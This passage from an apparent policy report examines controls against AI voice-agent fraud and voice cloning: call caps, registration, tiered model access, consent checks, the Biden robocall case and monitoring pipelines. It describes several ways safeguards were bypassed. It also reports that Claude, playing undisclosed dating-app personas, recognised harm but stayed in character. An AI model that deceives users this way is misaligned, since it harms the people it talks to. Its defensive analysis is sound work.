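If only one person in five answered, the totals would fall to about 120 and 12,000, but the ratio would stay the same. The profit figures use Heiding and colleagues' estimates for the AI voice systems that made money. A $15 picture of a forged ID would use up between a quarter and most of the profit from one account under the lower cap, but would hardly reduce it under the higher cap. Low caps therefore make identity checks more effective, because fraudsters have to pass them more often, but a fraudster who can open a hundred accounts cheaply avoids the cap altogether.

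The example assumes that detection takes six hours however fast the operator calls. In practice, a slower campaign produces fewer complaints per hour, so it may run for longer. Suppose one recipient in 500 complains, and the platform opens an investigation after five complaints and takes six hours to complete it. At 100 calls an hour, the fifth complaint arrives after 25 hours and the operator reaches 3,100 people. At 10,000 an hour, it arrives after 15 minutes and the operator reaches 62,500. The lower cap still prevents 95% of the calls, but the difference between the two totals is now a factor of 20 instead of 100.

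Some campaigns are too slow for a cap to matter. The fraudulent calls in the Telnyx case connected at an average of 66 an hour, so a cap of 100 would have changed little unless the callers made most of them in a short burst.

### What a low cap costs an honest operator

A cap of 100 calls an hour wouldn't affect a dental practice that makes 40 reminder calls a day, but it would delay a theatre that has to cancel that night's show. If the theatre started calling 3,000 ticket holders at 9 a.m. about a 7 p.m. performance, it would reach 1,000 of them in time, and the other 2,000 might still turn up. At 10,000 calls an hour, it could call everyone in 18 minutes. HighLevel moves calls above the daily limit to the next eligible day, which is too late for a same-day cancellation.

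Approval can also take longer than the deadline. Twilio requires customers to have an approved profile before they call US and Canadian numbers through its platform, and its *Requirements for Calling US and Canada Numbers* tells them to allow up to seven business days for the review.

A human reviewer who can grant exceptions would solve most of this. The reviewer could call the theatre's box office on its published number, read the agent's instructions and raise the cap for one day and one list of recipients. The platform could also afford to review every new operator's first campaign, since listening to 20 calls of 109 seconds takes 36 minutes and costs about $24 at $40 an hour. But a fraudster can run a harmless campaign first, so the platform needs to repeat the review when the operator changes its instructions or its type of recipient.

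### Deposits and earned limits

A deposit that the operator loses if it commits fraud can replace some of the waiting. On the estimates above, a $100 deposit would exceed the profit from six hours of fraud at 100 calls an hour, but at 10,000 calls an hour the deposit would have to be more than $5,000. A skilled bank impersonator could earn far more than those averages, and a deposit doesn't deter an operator who pays it with a stolen card. Honest operators can't use the money until the platform returns it.

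Bland's $299 fee has a similar effect, whether or not Bland intended it. It adds 15 cents per call for a fraudster who loses the account after one day and 2,000 calls, but only half a cent per call for an honest operator that makes 2,000 calls a day for a month.

Higher limits can also depend on the operator's record. For example, a platform could double the cap each time an operator makes ten hours' worth of calls at its current limit without a substantiated complaint. An operator starting at 100 calls an hour would need seven doublings and 127,000 calls to raise its cap above 10,000 an hour. At ViKing's prices, those calls would cost about $49,000. An honest operator could finish in seven ten-hour days with calls it would have made anyway, while a fraudster would have to pay for harmless calls that earn nothing.

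A fraudster could earn a higher limit more cheaply by making very short calls to its own numbers, so the platform should count only calls of normal length to many different people. A more serious weakness is that victims often don't complain. If the platform treats a lack of complaints as good conduct, a fraudster can earn a higher limit with scam calls, so the platform also needs monitoring that can detect scams nobody reports.

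### What registration did for text messages

Three countries have tried registering businesses that send bulk text messages. Their systems are the closest real-world test of these controls, although none produced a clean before-and-after comparison.

| Country | What senders register | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The business and each campaign | $330 million in reported text-scam losses, 2022 | $470 million, 2024 |
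| Singapore | The name shown as the sender | Last quarter of 2021 | 64% fewer text-scam cases by the second quarter of 2022 |
| India | The business, its sender name and each message template | 189,000 complaints about unregistered telemarketers, August 2024 | 151,000, October 2024 |

In the United States, mobile carriers require businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register with The Campaign Registry by identifying themselves, describing their campaign and supplying sample messages. Suppliers of bulk texting began blocking unregistered traffic in 2023. The FTC found that reports of text scams fell while losses grew. Registration may have stopped some cheap mass scams, but fraudsters also made more money from each victim. They can avoid the registry by using Apple's iMessage, the RCS messaging standard or banks of ordinary SIM cards, so the FTC's loss figures don't measure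 how well registration works for the texts it covers.

Singapore's registry protects the sender names, such as a bank's, that appear on texts in place of a phone number. It opened in March 2022 and became compulsory in January 2023, when phones began to show unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, reported the 64% drop while registration was still voluntary. The drop was measured from an unusually bad quarter, because scammers impersonating the bank OCBC had begun a wave of texts in December 2021 that eventually cost customers S$13.7 million. Banks removed links from their texts in January 2022, which probably explains part of the fall. Across all channels, police counted 23,933 scam cases in 2021 and 51,501 in 2024. The registry probably made it harder to impersonate a bank by text, but scammers still had many other ways to reach people.

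India has the strictest system. Carriers block any message that doesn't match a registered template, in which only marked fields may vary. When they switched this check on in March 2021, it blocked so many legitimate messages, including banks' one-time passwords, that the regulator suspended it for a week. In 2023 the regulator ordered businesses to verify their sender names and templates again because unauthorised telemarketers were misusing them.

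The 20% drop in complaints in India came years later, after the regulator ordered carriers in August 2024 to disconnect and blacklist unregistered telemarketers, so it is better evidence for disconnection than for templates. The drop was also measured over only two months, and the complaints cover calls as well as texts.

### Registering an agent that chooses its own words

Registering the business and the purpose of a campaign works as well for AI agents as for text messages, and so does Singapore's protection of names. A platform can record the business name an operator's agent may use and refuse names belonging to banks or public authorities unless the operator proves a connection to them.

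India's templates don't carry over, because an agent answers whatever the recipient says. Even a small fixed vocabulary of answers would make most agents useless. But a platform can fix some parts of a call:

- The opening sentence, which names the business and discloses that the caller is an AI.
- The agent's instructions, with a new review if the operator changes them.
- The phone numbers the agent displays or asks people to call back.
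- The web links it sends and the accounts to which it directs payments.
- The kinds of information it may request, such as an appointment time but not a password.

The platform's software can enforce the first four exactly. The last is harder to enforce because an agent can ask for a password in many ways, so the platform has to check the conversation. Approving an agent's instructions is also a weaker safeguard than approving a text message. ViKing's persona of an IT specialist might look acceptable to a reviewer who doesn't know that the operator has no connection to the company it calls.

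Payment destinations are probably the most useful item on the list, because a fraudster can easily reword a script but still needs somewhere to receive the money. Payment destinations do not help against scams that collect passwords, since the theft happens after the call.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI applies staged access to what a model will do, instead of how many people it can call. Security work needs this because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI started the programme as a pilot in February 2026, and in April announced that it would extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It now calls the programme Daybreak. OpenAI describes these levels:

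| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
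| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | The specialised model released in November 2026 |

The access level makes a large difference for the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into an attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Wrongly admitting someone to Blue therefore does much less harm than wrongly admitting them to Red, at least for this model and these requests.

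OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity before granting access to the extra capabilities. Some voice platforms sell higher call limits, but buying a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access. After approval, an administrator must still enable the capabilities for particular users or projects, and users then turn them on for a request. A voice platform could similarly require separate approval before an agent takes payments, uses a cloned voice or calls abroad.

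Individual members also need a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check connects a real person to the account at admission, while the key protects the account at each later login. According to OpenAI, the key must meet the FIDO2 login standard and hold a credential that nobody can copy off the device. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Those who later disable the protection can lose access and must verify their identity again before OpenAI considers restoring it.

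The key stops a thief who has only the password, but not an applicant who lied to get in. It also burdens honest users. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that someone has to buy, distribute and replace the keys, that they may be unavailable in some countries, and that people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle with them. It also warns that software cannot press a physical key each time it calls a model. If the user presses it only once, a thief can steal the session that follows. OpenAI exempts organisations from the individual rule and gives them a separate procedure. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests from an organisation's software must come from an approved internet address, which partly closes this gap.

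After finding a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked people to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

### Whether tiers favour large companies

O'Shei argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) that restricted access protects companies that can afford compliance but not the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies use. The rules for top-level access support this argument. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. Smaller organisations can get help through approved partners, but the partners named in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) are mostly large firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, and the partners keep control of the model. Small organisations therefore get some of the benefit through a service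 that large firms can sell.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI instead promised objective criteria and access for "legitimate actors large and small". It also reported that more than 1,000 open-source projects had received free security scanning. Its programme is broader than the initial release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). However, broad access to a weaker model does little for a maintainer who needs the most capable one.

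The objection is weaker for calls, because most small businesses need few of them, but it does apply to a new company whose business depends on high volume. Under the US registration system for texts, for example, T-Mobile set daily limits from 2,000 messages for the lowest-scoring senders to 200,000 for the highest, and automatically gave the top limit to companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US public companies. A stock exchange listing is evidence that a company exists and has money to lose, but a small company cannot get listed by behaving well.

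Toh and Jain (2026) propose in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, set the tiers for AI systems. That would reduce a developer's freedom to favour its own partners, but large companies could still afford more staff to deal with the independent body. For call limits, a platform can do more for small firms by publishing what earns a higher limit, accepting a deposit or a clean record in place of company size, and answering requests within a fixed time. A start-up without a famous name or an enterprise contract could then reach 10,000 calls an hour in about a week under the doubling rule.

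## Consent checks and tracing for cloned voices

Call limits do little to stop a fraudster who needs only one call, made in a voice the recipient trusts. In Heiding and colleagues' survey, the cloned voice of a "sister in distress" had the highest compliance rate.

A user clones a voice by giving the software a short recording of someone speaking. The software extracts the features that make the voice recognisable and can then read any text aloud in it. Ordinary uses include film dubbing and audio editing. A company that offers cloning can check beforehand that the speaker agreed and keep evidence that can later link a suspicious clip to an account.

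### Checks before the clone exists

The simplest check is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. This contract term gives the company grounds to close the account later, but it can't technically prevent a fraudster from ticking the box.

A spoken consent check is harder to fake. A complete version has four steps:

1. The service displays a sentence, with new wording for each attempt.
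2. The person whose voice it is reads the sentence into a microphone within a short time.
3. Speech recognition checks that the words match.
4. Voice-comparison software checks that the reader and the uploaded sample sound like the same person. If they don't, the service refuses to make the clone.

If the consent sentence is always the same, a fraudster can reuse an old recording of the person reading it. If the software doesn't check the words, any clip of the person talking will pass. If it doesn't compare the speaker's voice with the voice being cloned, the fraudster can read the sentence themselves. A check that covers all three still fails against someone who has already cloned the voice with another tool and uses that clone to read the sentence.

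The check also excludes some honest users. Someone who has lost their voice to illness and wants to rebuild it from old family videos can't read a new sentence aloud. To serve these users, a company needs staff who can accept other evidence.

To protect well-known people, a company can keep a list of blocked voices. It stores a numerical description of each listed voice, compares every new sample with these descriptions and refuses close matches. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online disinformation, tried to clone politicians' voices with several popular tools. Its *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) reports that only ElevenLabs blocked the voices of American and British politicians, but did not block those of major politicians from the European Union. Speechify and PlayHT produced convincing clones in all 40 of their test runs.

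ElevenLabs has since described its list as covering hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. Only a consent check can protect the private people whose voices fraudsters use to deceive their relatives, because even a longer list of public figures would not include them.

### Evidence that has to survive a phone call

A watermark is a faint pattern that the company's software adds to the sound, which listeners can't hear but the company's detector can find. Signed metadata is a label attached to the audio file that records where the file came from, and ElevenLabs uses a common standard for it called C2PA. The label is lost when someone plays the file over a phone line, because the line carries only sound. A watermark is more likely to survive, but phone lines cut off high frequencies and compress the rest, which can damage the pattern. Neither method warns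 the recipient during the call, because an ordinary phone has no detector.

A classifier is software that estimates how likely a clip is to be synthetic, and sometimes which company's product made it. It works without a hidden mark but needs good audio. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg ran a recording of a fake call from President Biden through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which gave a 2% likelihood that the clip was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. After Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, removed the background noise and silence, the same classifier gave an 84% match.

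Pindrop reached its own conclusion by cutting the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces and comparing them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. This worked for a call that thousands of people received and that journalists and prosecutors wanted to trace, but the victim of a private scam usually has no recording to analyse.

Account records can be more useful than either method. If a company stores the text of each clip with the account that requested it, an investigator who knows what the caller said can search for those words, even if the phone line was bad. This works only if the company has kept the text, which zero data retention prevents, and knows who holds the account. Honest customers lose some privacy, because the company also stores their text, from unpublished audiobooks to medical reminders.

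### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published the best-known comparison of these safeguards in March 2025, announcing the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Brookman (2025), the organisation's technology policy director, explained the method to a Senate committee two months later in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The testers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards, then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, without any technical help from the employee.

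Four of the six products let them do it easily.

| Product | Consent check | Weakness | Cost of a clone | Name or email enough to sign up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration | No technical check | $5 | No |
| Speechify | Declaration | No technical check | Free | Yes |
| PlayHT | Declaration | No technical check | Free | Yes |
| Lovo | Declaration | No technical check | Free | Yes |
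| Resemble AI | Live recording | Accepted a recording played from a computer | $1 | No |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | A clone from another service could read it | Free | Yes |

The prices and the Resemble AI workaround come from NBC News' *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do*, which describes Descript's check as the only somewhat effective one. But IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered Descript's check easy to bypass.

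Descript had the best consent check, so it was better placed than ElevenLabs to prevent cloning without consent. But it asked for almost no information at sign-up. ElevenLabs accepted a declaration of consent but took a payment, which left it better placed to trace whoever made such a clone. Consumer Reports wants companies to require a recording of a unique script and to collect the customer's name, email address and payment card, though a stolen card would defeat the tracing.

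Consumer Reports picked the six products to show a range of practices, so the four failures don't give a failure rate for the whole industry. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* also notes that the study relied partly on what companies reported about themselves, and that some did not reply. The central finding, that testers cloned a colleague's voice by making a declaration nobody checked, doesn't depend on the sample or the replies.

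### What has changed since the test

ElevenLabs responded that it already screened customers, blocked public figures' voices and used a "voice CAPTCHA", a spoken check of the kind described above. The testers encountered only a declaration, so the spoken check evidently did not apply to their clone.

Speechify has changed more visibly. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested it again with law students from UCLA and asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July, describes a new step that asks users to read a script aloud. The testers played a recording of someone saying something else, and Speechify accepted it. They could also skip the step by uploading an audio file. Cloning, which was free in 2025, now requires a plan advertised at $19 a month. This leaves a payment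 record, but the testers could use the finished clone from a free account.

The testers then gave Speechify the texts of well-known scams, including a grandchild's plea for $5,000 for bail and a boss's request for gift cards. Speechify read them all without a warning. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it read the fake call's message word for word, more than two years after the original call.

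The complaint comes from a group that wants regulators to act, and Speechify may dispute its legal claims. But the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat, and their results agree with those from 2024 and 2025.

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED (Axios, *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many attempts to clone a blocked voice the company had detected, how many it had stopped in time and how many had succeeded. Those numbers would be much better evidence than a description of the safeguard, because an outside tester sees only a few attempts.

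### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Biden call went out on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. It told Democrats to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered the call, to reconstruct how it was made.

Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden and denied knowing about the scheme. On the Friday, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of people, to prepare for about 25,000 calls. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance. By 10:13 he had two versions of the audio, made with ElevenLabs' software. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

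The FCC does not name the acquaintance. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), citing NBC News, identified him as Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana.

Kramer also chose the number that recipients would see, which he had found in a public election filing. It belonged to the family of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to get people to vote for Biden. Voice Broadcasting used the number as instructed and, with Kramer's permission, added a sentence telling people to call it to stop further calls. It placed 9,581 calls through an affiliated company, Life Corporation, which handed them to carriers. One carrier, Lingo Telecom, completed 3,978 calls and gave each one the highest attestation.

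| Link in the chain | Check before the calls | What a better check would have shown | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | None of his own | Biden had not authorised the message | $6 million FCC fine |
| Paul Carpenter | No authorisation from Biden | Kramer had no right to Biden's voice | Suspended ElevenLabs account |
| ElevenLabs | A payment card | The sample matched a sitting president's voice | No FCC fine |
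| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Life had certified that it verified its customers' numbers | The number's owners knew nothing about the calls | No FCC fine |
| Lingo Telecom | Life's certification, earlier research on Life and its 16-year record | Lingo had no evidence that Kramer could use the number | $1 million settlement |

#### Which check would have stopped it

ElevenLabs had the first chance to stop the call automatically. In January 2024, its published policy allowed clones of politicians' voices if listeners could clearly tell that they were parody, so a complete ban on Biden's voice would have blocked some permitted parody. ElevenLabs was blocking American politicians' voices by the time the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its test that spring. If ElevenLabs had refused to clone Biden's voice in January, Carpenter might simply have used Speechify or PlayHT.

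ElevenLabs found the account only after the calls had ended. Murphy and colleagues reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company learned of Pindrop's analysis that week, traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account.

Voice Broadcasting could have done the simplest effective check by phoning the number Kramer supplied and asking whether its owner wanted it displayed on thousands of calls. This would have taken a few minutes, required no knowledge of AI, and worked whichever tool had made the recording.

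Lingo relied on a promise from Life, a company it had known for 16 years. That history was evidence about Life's past traffic, but Lingo didn't know that the new calls came from Kramer and took no further steps to find out whether Life's customer was allowed to use the number.

#### What Lingo agreed to collect

The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo and settled for $1 million, on terms set out in FCC's *Order* (2024). For each business that buys one of its bulk connections to the phone network, Lingo must collect nearly the same details that Voximplant later agreed to obtain: the company's name, place of formation, good standing, registration number, address and phone number, what it sells, and who is authorised to act for it. Lingo must also confirm that no court or regulator has found the business in breach of robocall rules. Individual customers must supply fewer details. Lingo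 may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash for calls. Before it passes on calls from another carrier, it must confirm that the carrier has answered traceback requests on time for the past year. In April 2026, the FCC cited Lingo's settlement when it asked what information every carrier should collect.

The customer checks would probably not have stopped the Biden call. Life was an established company that could presumably have supplied every required item, and Kramer was a customer of Life's affiliate, not of Lingo.

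To address the actual mistake, another term lets Lingo give the highest attestation only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself assigned to the caller. Kramer's calls would have received a lower attestation, and other carriers might then have labeled or blocked some of them, though they would not have had to. The rule also affects honest businesses. For example, a clinic that keeps a number from its previous carrier can no longer get the highest attestation through Lingo, even if it can prove that the number is its own.

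#### The fines, the trial and the lawsuit

Kramer's fine comes to about $626 per call, and Lingo's settlement to about $251 for each call it signed. The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm, and pursued Lingo over its attestations. Neither penalty was for cloning a voice. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed that the existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated voices.

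Kramer said he arranged the call to warn people about the technology. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). A separate federal civil suit against him had moved forward that March, according to a list of earlier coverage in WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025).

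Investigators traced the call using both voice analysis, which led to ElevenLabs, and phone records, which led through Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting to Kramer. Kramer left much more evidence than a careful fraudster would have, because he used email, a familiar payment app and established companies.

### Fraud cases and the missing name of the tool

In most frauds with cloned voices, the public record doesn't show which software the criminals used. Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs describes four such frauds, from a 2019 case to one that led to a sentencing in 2025, but doesn't identify the tool used in any of them. They include a $35 million theft through a bank in Hong Kong and a British energy company's loss of more than $240,000.

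The 2025 case is the best documented of the recent ones. A court sentenced a Bronx man to four to eight years in prison for his part in a "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. He took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families who believed a loved one needed bail. One victim described hearing "my son's voice full of terror". The evidence of cloning in Hassan's account is what the victims heard, and frightened people can mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's. Without a recording or the software, it is hard to tell whether a voice company could have prevented the calls.

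By contrast, Mirage Security traced the voices in the p1bot phishing service described earlier to ElevenLabs and identified the accounts behind them, so ElevenLabs could act against those accounts. But a consent check on cloning would not have caught the voices, because they imitated a bank's automated messages rather than a particular person.

Consumer Reports collected similar stories from its members in 2024. A member in Indiana told a caller they had heard of such scams, and the caller offered to put "Nate" on the line. The voice "sounded exactly like my Nate", the member wrote. A voice like a nephew's also deceived a member from Massachusetts who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence. These accounts show how convincing the calls can be, but they don't identify any cloning tool or measure how common cloning is.

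It is difficult to judge the voice companies without knowing which tools criminals use. Better consent checks could prevent a good deal of fraud if most criminals use commercial services, but would mainly inconvenience honest customers if most use software on their own computers. Police could help by asking arrested fraudsters which tool they used and recording the answer.

### Cloning software that anyone can download

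Some developers publish voice-cloning models for anyone to download. A user who runs one on their own computer needs no account, and no company checks consent, compares the sample with a list of blocked voices or records the text to be spoken. A developer can build in a watermark, as Resemble AI did with its free cloning model Chatterbox, but anyone with a copy of the code can delete the watermarking step. The developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

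Running such software takes more skill than using a website, though perhaps not much more. In September 2025, the security company NCC Group found that people with "even limited technical and financial means" could clone voices live, a finding cited in Hassan's letter. With live cloning, a human scammer can answer questions in the stolen voice.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn, a journalist at The Register, that open-source cloning software complicates matters but that companies' safeguards are still worthwhile. Her view is reasonable for people like Carpenter, who produced the Biden audio for $150 within 76 minutes of receiving the script. An obstacle that delays such a person by an evening might be enough to deter them. Her view is less convincing for an organised group that can install the software once and use it for years.

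Downloadable models also weaken the consent checks of commercial services, because a fraudster can use one to read out the required sentence in the victim's voice. The check therefore has to detect synthetic speech as well as compare voices, and it will sometimes reject a real person with a poor microphone.

A voice-agent platform controls which voices its agents use, so it can require evidence of consent for every cloned voice, including one that an operator made elsewhere and uploaded or connected from another supplier. It can also call the person whose voice was cloned, using contact details it found independently of the operator. A fraudster with a home computer and a separate phone line avoids these checks, but has to build and run the calling system without the platform. Most honest operators would lose little if platforms required consent, since a stock voice works just as well for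 tasks such as confirming dental appointments.

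## Monitoring what operators do with their agents

An operator can pass every check at sign-up and start defrauding people a month later, or a thief can take over its account. A platform has to monitor what the agents do to discover either problem. Traffic signals come from records of calls, accounts and payments, and a platform can use them without knowing what anyone said. Content signals come from an agent's instructions, the transcripts of its conversations and the actions it takes with tools.

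### Traffic signals

| Signal | What it may mean | Honest operator with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most calls last a few seconds | Recipients hang up on unwanted calls | A clinic with ten-second reminders |
| Few people answer | The operator is working through a bought or random list | A lender whose borrowers avoid its calls |
| The displayed numbers keep changing | The operator drops numbers once carriers label them as spam | A firm that uses a local number in each town |
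| Call volume jumps | A fraud campaign has begun, or a thief has the account | A theatre cancelling tonight's show |
| Complaints or tracebacks arrive | Recipients didn't want the calls, or lost money | A debt collector that follows the rules |
| Payment cards fail or change often | The operator is paying with stolen cards | A new firm with a low credit limit |

Very short calls are a standard sign of mass robocalling, and state attorneys general cite them in their lawsuit against the carrier Avid Telecom. Call length is less useful for detecting an agent that holds a conversation. ViKing's scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average, about as long as it takes to book an appointment.

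Every pattern in the table can have an honest explanation, so a platform learns more by comparing an operator's current activity with its past activity and with the use it described at sign-up. If a clinic has made 40 calls a day for a year and suddenly makes 4,000 a day to another country, it has either changed its business or had its account taken over. Banks similarly compare an account's activity with its stated purpose.

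Account details can add to the suspicion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts whose users relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections routed through private homes. The users were copying Claude's abilities to train a rival model, but a fraudulent operator has similar reasons to hide. Many honest start-ups also pay with virtual cards, so this evidence is weak by itself.

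### Content signals

An agent's instructions take less work to check than other content because a platform only has to reread them when they change. They may name a bank the operator has no connection with, or tell the agent to deny being an AI.

Transcripts reveal more. The agent's half may contain a request for a password or one-time code, which few businesses need to ask for by phone. The recipient's half can be just as useful. Someone who asks how the caller got their number, or says they have already reported the calls, is complaining even if they never contact the platform. But victims who trust the agent won't object.

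Tool calls record an agent's actions, and some of those actions have hardly any innocent explanation. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the agent typed a customer's login into a bank's website while the customer was still on the phone. A platform that supplies the browser could detect this without interpreting the conversation.

Sometimes none of these measures is enough. A China-based app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that these personas talked with at least 25,000 users during two weeks in April 2026, and that users paid to keep messaging. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, but its instructions otherwise read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot. No single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

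To recognise the fraud, a reviewer had to look at the apps and see what they promised their users. Message volume would not have revealed it, because the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 94 per user, and a popular, honest companion service might do the same. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its replies might have found those cases.

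### A monitoring pipeline, step by step

Suppose a platform has 100,000 operators, each of which makes 40 calls a day. At 109 seconds per call, listening to all 4 million calls would take about 121,000 hours every day. Platforms and model developers therefore use cheap software to decide what deserves more expensive attention:

1. **Cheap filter.** Simple rules or a small model check every call for a few warning signs, such as a request for a one-time code or a jump in volume.
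2. **Classifier.** A more capable model reads the calls that the filter selects and estimates how likely each is to break the rules.
3. **Account summary.** Another model summarises the account's sessions together, along with its traffic and what the operator said about its business.
4. **Human review.** A person reads the summary, opens the conversations that matter, and looks up the operator's website or contacts the operator.
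5. **Action.** The platform clears the operator, asks for an explanation, lowers its call limit, pauses an agent or closes the account. It then uses the result to correct the filter and the classifier.

If the classifier cost one cent per call, running it on every call would cost $40,000 a day. If a filter costing a hundredth of a cent per call ran first and passed on only 1% of calls, the total would be $800. However, any misuse the filter missed would not reach the classifier. A platform can measure how much is missed by also sending the classifier a small random sample of calls. OpenAI does something similar under one of its privacy arrangements, where it may keep both flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.

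The account summary is most useful for detecting slow or polite fraud. One call in which an agent asks for a date of birth is unremarkable, but 300 such calls are suspicious when the company says it sells garden furniture. In 2025 Anthropic described a method of this kind for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can see patterns across many sessions. Monitoring accounts one at a time still misses misuse that someone has split among accounts with no visible link.

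The order of the steps can also depend on how dangerous the activity is. If an agent is typing strangers' passwords into a bank's website, the platform should pause it immediately and have a person review the case afterwards.

### How model developers describe their monitoring

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators detect suspicious activity, examine what the user was doing, try to establish who is responsible, then ban the accounts and use the findings to improve detection. Leads come from software, enforcement staff, partners and public sources.

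Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee can read conversations with the company's most capable models. Once an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

In a case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Such research can also serve vaccine development, so the text alone did not show whether the request was misuse. Anthropic says it investigated further partly because the work was planned for a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Who was making the request and where mattered more than its wording, and a voice platform checking for phone fraud faces the same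 sort of judgement.

OpenAI's existing checks on customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announces Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but does not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share content when it appeals.

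Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses them and sends flags directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the customer is a bank whose access key has been stolen. If the customer is the fraudster, the alert only warns them to stop or move elsewhere. A model developer can reasonably send alerts to a voice platform, which can then examine the operator, but the platform should let only thoroughly vetted operators review their own alerts. OpenAI at least keeps the limited signal and can act on it.

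Google ordinarily collects less data. According to its *Abuse monitoring*, Google first runs automated classifiers, then logs prompts if the classifiers find suspicious activity that needs investigation. Most customers therefore don't have their prompts stored for abuse monitoring, but investigators may have no record of what an account did before it was first flagged.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, usually lets customers explain or fix a problem before it suspends them, unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. That is fair to an honest operator, but a voice platform should pause outgoing calls while it waits for a response. A pause would protect the people being called and be less disruptive than closing the account.

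### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.5% of a platform's 100,000 operators are abusive, and that a detector catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 450 of the 500 abusive operators and 1,990 of the 99,500 honest ones. Only about 18% of the 2,440 flags are correct.

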